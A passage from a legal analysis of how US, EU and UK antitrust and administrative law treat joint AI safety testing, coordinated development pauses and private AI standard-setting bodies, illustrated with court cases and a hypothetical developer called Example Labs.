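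The people who run a standard can also misuse it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the leading safety code for boilers, which covered the devices that cut off fuel when water runs low. An executive of the dominant maker of these devices sat on the responsible committee and helped draft an inquiry about the kind of device that a new competitor, Hydrolevel, was selling. The committee's chairman replied on the society's letterhead, suggesting that the device was unsafe, and the dominant firm's sales staff used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though the society had gained nothing. An AI standards body that lets developers' employees interpret its tests would take on a similar risk.

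*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how easily companies can capture a vote on a safety standard. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court still said that private safety standards can help buyers and should be judged under the rule of reason when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out members' commercial bias. A standards body for AI should therefore limit the votes of the companies whose models it judges and record the technical reasons for each decision.

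Joint research carries a different danger, which is that no company tries to introduce a safeguard first. American carmakers began working together on smog in the 1950s and agreed to share their patents without charge. In the 1969 lawsuit over delayed pollution equipment, the government alleged that they had also agreed to install new controls only on dates they all accepted. The carmakers admitted nothing, but in the consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order) they accepted a ban on conspiring to delay pollution controls and on exchanging confidential technical information about them. AI developers that share safeguards should leave each company free to introduce a better one before the others are ready.

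### Whether danger can justify a restraint

*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is the case that troubles lawyers most. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public.

The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

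AI developers who say that racing makes them skimp on safety make much the same argument. They can't expect a court to be more lenient just because more is at stake. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to give college sport special treatment for its social value, and said it had regularly turned down such requests. Safety arguments for restraints that reduce competition "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason, according to Just Security.

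Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might then look more favorably on a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. Harm to non-customers only weakly distinguishes AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The design of the pause is a stronger distinction, because the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, whereas a pause could cover only models that have failed.

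Another argument relies on market failure, in which competition alone gives customers a bad result. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), an association of dentists had restricted members' advertising of discounts and quality. The FTC condemned the restrictions after only a brief analysis. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they needed a closer look, because patients can't easily judge dental work or check a dentist's claims, and limits on advertising might therefore make competition more honest. An appeals court later found that the FTC had not proved any harm to competition.

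*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from LawAI, applies this reasoning to AI. It proposes that a professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, forbid its members from building unsafe AI. For courts to judge it under the rule of reason, such a standard would have to come from the profession, correct a market failure and have no direct effect on price or output. A company-wide pause would fail the output condition. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason to the standard, not that the standard would survive it.

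The kind of market failure also matters. When customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a shared test can improve competition by giving them that information. Catastrophic risk to outsiders is an externality, a harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Even fully informed customers might buy too much of a product that endangers others. The obvious remedy is to sell less of it, but antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to do that.

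Some courts have been more flexible. In the 1980s MIT and the eight Ivy League universities agreed to base financial aid only on need, and jointly worked out how much each student's family should pay. The government sued, and in 1993 a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider MIT's claim that the agreement opened the universities to more poor students. But MIT also argued that a wider mix of students improved the education, which benefits customers. Developers would be wise to look for a similar benefit to customers, such as models that hospitals can trust.

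Others think courts should not weigh safety against lost competition at all. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. The same expert worried that companies would soon ask for credit for other social goals. Under current law, a judge would probably rule closer to this expert's reading of the case, so a developer should not sign an agreement to pause in the hope that the danger will excuse it.

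### Partial protections and their gaps

Congress has protected some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which grew out of a 1984 law, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures in research, testing and production. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Companies that defeat a damages suit may be able to recover their legal fees.

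Companies that jointly design tests or compare measurements of their models could probably use this law. It has several gaps, though:

- The guarantee applies to making or performing a contract, so informal calls between researchers may fall outside it.
- It excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need.
- It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products, and therefore most pauses.

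In 2004 Congress extended the law to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part in them. An AI standards body could therefore be sure that courts would judge it under the rule of reason, but the developers on its committees could not.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement to reassure companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyber threats. The statement concerned technical details such as the signatures of malicious software, and according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it did not settle whether companies may discuss release dates or the pace of development. The agencies also could not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2015, Congress followed with a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat information. That exemption might cover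 a warning about AI agents attacking a network, but it wouldn't cover an agreement about how fast to train the next model.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. The department may say that it has no present intention to challenge the plan, decline to say what it will do, or warn that it would sue. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Either process often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have found an urgent flaw. Both would be more useful for a standing programme of joint tests, although a favourable answer still leaves private plaintiffs free to sue.

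Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. The guidelines created a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. A separate zone covered research if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

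The 20% limit would have been little use to the leading developers. If five companies each had a fifth of the market, any two of them would have 40%. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that a body called ICLE has proposed a 25% limit for joint research, which those two companies would also exceed.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines at the end of the Biden administration, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman. On 23 February 2026, under new leadership, they asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The Justice Department called the withdrawal abrupt and said it had left companies without guidance. Several commenters, including the research organisation RAND, asked the agencies to address AI risks, according to Just Security. The comment period closed in May, and on 1 July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the revision was still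 in progress. No replacement is publicly known as of early December.

### The dispute over an exemption

The uncertainty already affects what companies discuss. Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and American companies want to stop them. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had spoken only cautiously about detecting distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed antitrust law. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage the companies from cooperating.

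Amodei's answer to this uncertainty is the narrow waiver he asked for in September. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he saw no need for a waiver for the companies to talk about safety, The Indian Express reported. The two companies disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending talks, which may well be lawful without a waiver. Amodei also wants limits on progress, which are much harder to defend.

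Ferguson said that companies that ask for regulation are asking for barriers against new competitors, and that if they also want an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome. Even so, a safety standard that only a rich company can afford to meet would keep his company out as effectively as a boycott.

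Other current and former officials think existing law leaves enough room for safety collaboration. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and Mondaq reports that the department is considering guidance. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

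A company cannot tell from any of these statements whether it may join a pause. Kanter's depends on the meaning of "legitimate", and a meeting with Woodward would not protect a company from customer lawsuits. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, said his team wanted a strong American AI industry without collusion on key technology, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Officials who say the law is clear enough could show this by describing a pause they would allow.

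The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without a defined limit could gradually go too far.

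In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) takes a position between the panel's and Amodei's. He rejects a general exemption but wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. He would also amend the 1993 research statute to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review.

One senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed risks, including biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk, and notify the Justice Department before joining a delay. The department could still ask a court to stop the conduct.

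A Just Security article says these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, though it was written by people who gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill. The word "exclusively" may be a bigger obstacle for honest companies than the article acknowledges. A pause saves money and holds back rivals, so a plaintiff could nearly always point to a second motive. Congress is not known to have voted on the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

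Legislation that bound every developer would avoid most of this trouble, and Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in his second essay in November.

### Two agreements by Example Labs

Suppose Example Labs and three rivals together have 80% of the American market for AI subscriptions. In one contract, they agree to share their methods of testing for biological weapons, and each company keeps the right to decide what to release and when. In another, they turn clause 3 into a joint promise that all four will stop training as soon as any of their models reaches threshold T.

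| Issue | Sharing test methods | Pausing at threshold T |
|---|---|---|
| Likely test | Rule of reason | Per se rule, unless the court thinks the arrangement too unfamiliar |
| Harm to competition | Hard to find unless the companies also share business plans or exclude a rival | The delay itself, if the rule of reason applies |
| Benefit the companies can claim | Better tests at lower cost, and results that customers can compare | Lower risk of catastrophe, which *Professional Engineers* probably rules out |
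| Less restrictive alternative | Probably none that works as well | Sharing tests, or stopping only the model that reached T |
| Research statute | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |

The companies could still carry out the testing agreement in ways that harm competition. Researchers who get access to a rival's unreleased models may learn what it is about to sell and when. Example Labs could reduce this risk by having an outside evaluator run the tests and return each company's results only to that company. The four companies should also let smaller developers use the testing methods, and none should promise to wait for the others before adopting a better test.

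The pause is much harder to defend. As drafted, it would stop all four companies even when only one has built a dangerous model, so a plaintiff could easily propose a narrower rule. The companies could limit the pause to models that fail an independent test, set an end date and ask the Justice Department for a review letter first. Those changes would strengthen their argument for the rule of reason, but the companies would still need to show a benefit to competition at the second step.

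## Collective safety rules under European competition law

An American court would probably refuse to weigh the safety benefits of a joint pause against the competition it removes. European law has two routes that allow something closer to that weighing, but a pause would have trouble qualifying for either.

The main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can apply to an agreement that American companies sign in California if they carry it out in the EU or if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there.

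### The steps of Article 101

An enforcer first has to show that companies coordinated, whether by making an agreement, following a decision of an association they belong to, or engaging in a "concerted practice". A concerted practice is a looser form of coordination in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a single meeting can be enough to establish one.

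Public announcements can also raise competition concerns. Container shipping lines used to publish planned price increases, often weeks ahead, and the European Commission worried that this let them test whether rivals would follow. In 2016 fourteen lines accepted binding limits on such announcements. Their announcements had given amounts and dates, whereas the AI executives who answered Amodei's essay gave neither.

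An industry standards body would probably count as an association. In *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), the CJEU treated the German football federation as one because its member associations include clubs that do business. The federation's rules could have fallen outside competition law if the German state had expressly given it the power to make them and kept control over its use of that power, but the state had not.

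The next question is whether the coordination restricts competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is so harmful by nature that the enforcer doesn't have to prove its effects. Under the CJEU's *European Superleague Company* (2023), judges identify such a restriction from the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its aims. The companies' good intentions do not rule one out. If the agreement has no anticompetitive object, the enforcer must compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement and show an appreciable difference.

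Good intentions do little to protect an agreement between competitors from European competition law. Ireland's beef industry had too many plants, so its ten largest processors planned to cut capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying the others to close. In 2008 the CJEU held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors only wanted to rescue their industry.

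Unlike the American per se rule, a finding against the companies at this step does not end the case. Under Article 101(3), even a restriction by object is lawful if the companies prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, by enough to make up for the harm to competition.
2. Users get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
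4. The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

They must prove all four "through convincing arguments and evidence", and the gains must be genuine and quantifiable.

### Private rules with a public purpose

Some private rules that restrict competition fall outside Article 101 and so need no exemption. The Dutch bar prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, and a lawyer named Wouters challenged the ban. In 2002 the CJEU accepted that the ban restricted competition but allowed it, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and client information confidential.

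The CJEU extended this reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006), as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2024) explains. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for the steroid nandrolone argued that the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules restricted competition. The rules limited what athletes could do, but they protected athletes' health and the fairness of the sport. The swimmers had not shown that the limit on nandrolone was disproportionate.

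The test that grew out of these cases requires that a rule pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest, that its means be genuinely necessary for that aim, and that any restriction of competition go no further than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a legitimate aim, so an AI developer who read only *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* might expect a carefully written agreement to pause development to pass.

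Three judgments of 21 December 2023 made that much less likely. In *Superleague*, the organisers of a proposed football competition challenged rules that required them to get approval from FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football associations. In *International Skating Union*, two Dutch speed skaters challenged rules that exposed them to a lifetime ban for entering an unauthorised event. BCLP's *Showing anti-competitiveness the red card* reports that the Commission had found against the skating union in 2017 and that a lower EU court had upheld most of its decision. *Royal Antwerp* concerned rules that required clubs to include a minimum number of locally trained players in their squads.

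The CJEU held in *Superleague* that the *Wouters* test does not apply to restrictions by object, whatever public interest the rule serves. As Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* points out, a court must therefore decide whether a rule is a restriction by object before it can apply the test. The football and skating approval rules failed at that first stage. In *Royal Antwerp*, the CJEU left the Belgian court to classify the rules on local players.

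The approval rules failed because FIFA and UEFA sold their own competitions while deciding whether rivals could enter the market, and they had no transparent, objective criteria for the decision. The CJEU accepted that a sport may need some system of approval. A body set up by the leading AI developers to approve new models would have the same conflict of interest. It would need to publish its criteria in advance, apply them equally to its founders' models, and avoid requirements that a smaller company could not realistically meet.

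A joint pause would probably count as a restriction by object. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a promise to stop training limits technical development directly. It also limits capacity, as the beef processors' plan did.

The companies' best reply is that nobody has experience of such a pause. In *Budapest Bank* (2020), the CJEU said judges need reliable and robust experience before they treat a type of agreement as harmful by nature. But the Commission has already treated one unfamiliar restriction on technical development this way.

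### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which helps turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can remove more pollution, but the carmaker may then have to fit a larger AdBlue tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche discussed this technology in regular technical meetings. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and shared an understanding of how much of it an average car would use. DieselNet quotes the Commission's finding that this removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirements, which the Commission called "over-fulfilment". The conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021).

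The Commission fined the companies €875,189,000 in July 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The others admitted their part and settled, so no court reviewed the decision. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said all five had the technology to do better than the law required but had avoided competing to use that technology to its full potential, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

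The car emissions decision was the first EU cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without any price fixing or market sharing. The Commission cut the fines by 20% for this reason, a reduction that Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* also describes. AI developers that agreed to a pause could hope for a similar reduction, but the carmakers' case suggests that novelty would not stop the Commission from finding a restriction by object.

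The carmakers had agreed on a ceiling, so each could count on the others not to do much better than the law required. Every car might still have met the legal limit. The American government had accused American carmakers of something similar in 1969. AI developers would also create a ceiling if they agreed to test for four dangers and no others.

By contrast, a floor stops companies from doing worse than an agreed level but leaves them free to do better. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine producers and importers to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement removed some cheap machines from sale, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times that cost. Manufacturers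 could still compete to build more efficient machines.

A minimum standard can still restrict competition if small companies can't afford to meet it. Companies can also turn the minimum into a maximum by telling one another how far above it they plan to go. But the Commission told the carmakers that they could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck and discuss the fluid's quality, and Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* stresses that rivals may work together on sustainability when this helps competition.

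Although its purpose is safety, a joint pause caps progress by stopping a company from training a better model even if it has found a way to do so safely. An agreement not to release any model that fails a given safety test is closer to a minimum standard, because a developer can release its model as soon as it passes.

### What the 2023 guidelines allow

The Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines*, revised in 2023, explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. They contain a chapter on standards in general and another on sustainability agreements.

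A general standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. This protection has no market-share limit, so it can apply even in an industry led by a few companies. But it doesn't cover a standard that participants promise to follow.

The sustainability chapter is more generous to binding standards. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* describes a "soft safe harbour", under which a sustainability standard is not considered harmful to competition if it meets six conditions:

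1. The process is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. No company has to join.
3. Members may adopt stricter standards of their own.
4. They do not exchange commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
5. Outsiders have effective and fair access to the result.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

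Members can bind themselves to the standard as a minimum and still qualify. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls this a step change. The third condition rules out a ceiling like the carmakers'. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* notes that a standard that fails one of the conditions is not automatically unlawful, because customers may still have enough alternatives.

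The leading AI developers would have a combined market share above 20%, so they would have to rely on the other half of the sixth condition. They could probably do so for a testing standard. If a shared test cost Example Labs $6 million a year, the cost would be 10 cents a month for each of its five million American subscribers. A standard that delayed every new model by six months would be harder to defend, since customers would be using worse models in the meantime.

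Whether AI safety counts as sustainability is unsettled. The guidelines define the term broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, and refer to the needs of future generations. A developer could plausibly argue that this definition covers preventing an engineered pandemic. But the Commission wrote the chapter mainly with the environment and working conditions in mind, and Colangelo (2024) finds that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional approach while accepting broader kinds of benefit.

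If a developer won that argument, it could also use the guidelines' passage on agreements that look anticompetitive by object. Under that passage, if companies show that an agreement's main object is sustainability, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature, the authority must examine its effects. For a pause, this might make the *Wouters* test available again. However, the guidelines can't overrule the CJEU, so a court could still treat the pause as a restriction by object.

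The guidelines also help with the second condition for an exemption, because users' fair share can include benefits they enjoy as members of the public. People who pay for AI subscriptions would be among the victims of a catastrophe, so they would benefit from a lower risk of one. Measuring that benefit is the greater difficulty. The washing-machine makers could calculate how much electricity their agreement would save, but there is no accepted way to calculate how far a six-month pause would reduce the risk of disaster. The Commission's favourable opinion on a French wine-sector agreement in 2025, given under special rules for agriculture, also concerned fairly tangible benefits. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* mentions reduced pesticide use and no appreciable price increases.

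### Asking Brussels or London

Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and companies now have to assess for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concluded that Europe had no waiver to grant. That is right about formal exemptions, but the Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on new questions. In July 2025 it issued them to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment jointly and to carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly. These letters do not bind national courts.

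Neither the Commission nor Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is known to have issued guidance in 2025 or 2026 on safety cooperation between AI developers. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models in a speech on 16 September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her speech stated a political position and did not give companies permission to coordinate. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that month that he knew of no approach from Anthropic about pacing and that the Commission would not enter such bilateral talks anyway, according to *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

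The EU's top antitrust enforcer spoke about AI the day after von der Leyen's speech. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reported concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. If the Commission believes that competition reduces AI risk, as the headline suggests, it will be hard to persuade the Commission that less competition would make people safer.

The CMA's recent paper on AI agents deals with collusion and market power, according to the National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*. British law has its own version of Article 101, with similar conditions for exemption. British courts do not have to follow EU judgments made after 2020, so they could apply *Wouters* more generously than *Superleague* allows. The CMA has an open-door policy for companies planning environmental agreements, but its 2023 guidance does not extend to wider social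 aims such as AI safety.

In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts considers it possible for companies to hold carefully structured talks on common safety standards that do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing. Until an authority gives clearer guidance, such talks are probably the safest form of cooperation.

### The two agreements in Europe

Suppose Example Labs and its three rivals also hold 80% of the European market. Their contract to share test methods counts as an agreement, but its object is better testing, so an enforcer would have to prove a harmful effect. The companies could make that very difficult by letting other developers help write the methods and use them. They could not rely on the EU's exemption for joint research, because it does not cover competitors with a combined market share above 25%.

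The result could change if the four also promised to run only the shared tests. None could then gain an advantage by testing more thoroughly, and the agreement would resemble the carmakers'.

The pause at threshold T would probably be a restriction by object, so the companies would need an exemption. They could argue that safer AI is technical progress that benefits users, but they would have to support the claim with figures. The pause would probably fail the indispensability test, since a narrower pause could apply to the dangerous model alone. With 80% of the market, the companies would also struggle to show that enough competition remained, although they would still compete on price and on the models they had already trained.

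Example Labs could improve its chances by replacing the pause with a rule that no member may release a model until it passes an independent test. The rule would still delay some products, and a court might still object if the test kept smaller rivals out. But the companies could argue that the rule's object was to set a minimum level of safety, and if a court agreed, they could use the *Wouters* test.

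## When a private rule-maker is treated as a public body

When California's Attorney General sues Example Labs for skipping a promised test, the court reviews what the company did under its framework. Occasionally a court goes further and reviews the organisation that made the rules as if it were a public authority. The judge then considers whether the organisation had lawful power to decide, treated the people affected fairly, and had rational reasons. The organisation can therefore lose even if it followed its own rules exactly. The claimant is usually someone the rules have shut out or punished, such as a small developer whose model failed an industry body's test.

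### Public function and consent in Britain

In the 1980s the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a private body, wrote and applied the rules for company takeovers in Britain. No statute had created it, and it had no contract with the companies it ruled on. Datafin, a bidder in a takeover contest, complained that the Panel had wrongly cleared a rival.

The Court of Appeal held in *Datafin* (1987) that it could review the Takeover Panel's decision. The Panel was performing a public function, because the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating, and companies that defied the Panel risked penalties such as losing their stock exchange listing. Datafin still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with the decision.

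*Aga Khan* (1993) shows that a private body can control a whole sport without being subject to judicial review. The Jockey Club disqualified the Aga Khan's filly from a major race after a drug test, and he asked for judicial review. The Court of Appeal accepted that the club controlled British racing and that the government might have had to create a regulator if the club had not existed, but it refused to review the decision. The government had not made the club part of any official system, and the club's power over the Aga Khan came from his agreement to race under its rules. If the club had treated him unfairly, he could sue under that agreement.

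A claimant seeking judicial review of an AI body in Britain would therefore need to show that the government had built the body into its own system of control, not merely that the body's decisions mattered a great deal.

### State actors in American law

In the United States, the constitutional duties to respect free speech and follow fair procedures bind the government. They apply to a private organisation only if a court finds that it is a "state actor", which courts rarely do.

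*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. The nonprofit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and they sued under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. It held that a private organisation's function makes it a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function, as they have with running elections. Being chosen by the city and heavily regulated did not make the nonprofit a state actor. A body that tests AI models would almost certainly not qualify on the basis of its function, since private companies were testing models before any government did.

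The Constitution generally binds only government, but in *Brentwood Academy* (2001) the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that it applied to a private association that regulated school sports in Tennessee, because the association was closely entangled with the state. Public schools made up 84% of its members, their staff largely ran it, and state education officials sat on its governing bodies. A private school had sued after the association punished it for breaking recruiting rules. The association won the case six years later because its rule did not violate the school's right to free speech.

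California courts require some private organizations to follow fair procedures even where the Constitution does not. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), the state's highest court held that an insurer may owe a doctor notice and a hearing before dropping him from its approved list, if removal would seriously damage his ability to practise. A developer could argue that this rule also covers a dominant AI certifier, though the leading cases protect individual professionals, not technology companies.

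### Giving an industry power over its members

A different limit applies when lawmakers give private companies power over their competitors. A 1935 federal statute let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck down the statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling that grant of power "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

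The government can still take private advice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a federal programme that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the programme needs, but the Federal Communications Commission decides what telecoms carriers must pay.

Horse racing is a closer comparison to AI safety. Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport and required the FTC to approve any rule consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the authority too much power because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change them. Congress could similarly ask AI developers to propose capability thresholds, as long as an agency could reject or rewrite them. California's SB 53 mostly avoids the problem because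 each developer writes rules only for itself.

States must also supervise an industry-run regulator to protect it from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board consisted mainly of practising dentists, and it sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no antitrust immunity, although it was officially a state agency. When active members of an industry control a regulator, a state official outside the industry must review the substance of its decisions and be able to veto or change them. A licensing board run by employees of the leading AI developers would need the same supervision.

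### Certifiers and private standards in the EU

European law gives more weight to a private body's control over a market. In *Fra.bo* (2012), the DVGW, a German association, cancelled its certificate for an Italian company's copper pipe fittings after introducing a new test. German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements, and only the DVGW could certify them. The CJEU held that because the DVGW effectively controlled entry to the German market, it had to follow the rules on the free movement of goods, which normally restrict governments.

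An AI subscription is probably a service, but the CJEU has long applied the parallel rules on services to some private organisations. Those rules protect companies established in the EU, so Example Labs would probably have to bring such a claim through a European subsidiary.

The EU also treats some privately written standards as law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began when stone containing the mineral pyrite damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The contract for the stone referred to a European standard written by a private organisation. The CJEU held that the standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised its writing and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, which gave it legal effects. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the CJEU added that the public's interest in knowing the law required the Commission to release the toy safety standards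 at issue.

Under these two rulings, a text becomes part of public law without its author becoming a public authority. The rulings would probably cover standards that the Commission publishes under the AI Act, since a developer that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply. The code of practice does not create the same presumption, and a single company's framework resembles a public standard even less.

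### Which AI rule-makers might qualify

| Rule-maker | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, for its own models | No | No | No |
| Industry body that sets thresholds | Possible if the government relies on it instead of regulating | Unlikely unless officials help to run it | Possible if its approval controls market access |
| Evaluator whose approval the law requires before release | Probably | Uncertain, but a challenge to the delegation is plausible if no agency can overrule it | Probably |
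| Auditor that reports but cannot block a release | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The source of the evaluator's power matters a great deal. If Example Labs has only promised not to release a model without an evaluator's approval, the evaluator's power rests on consent, as the Jockey Club's did, and Example Labs could sue under the contract if the evaluator broke it. If a statute requires the approval, developers can't avoid the evaluator by ending the contract, so a court has more reason to impose public duties on it.

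California's new auditors belong in the last row. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create an official system for AI auditing but give auditors no power over releases.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must report whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

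The other law lets the agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

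An earlier draft would have given private bodies much more authority. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Attorney General would have designated organisations to certify AI models and withdraw certification. In injury cases, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A certifier with those powers would have resembled a public authority much more closely.

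Under the enacted laws, the state agency has the clearest duty of fairness. Before removing an auditor from the register, it must explain why in writing and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A developer that disputes an audit can complain to the agency or sue under its contract, but under *Halleck*, registration would not make the auditor a state actor.

That could change if California makes audits a condition of release. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom moved some deadlines forward to 2027. He also asked for recommendations on placing designated auditors inside frontier laboratories and having them verify developers' safety frameworks.

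### When a pledge is really the government's decision

A company can also carry out a government decision without an official role. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said a state is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's.

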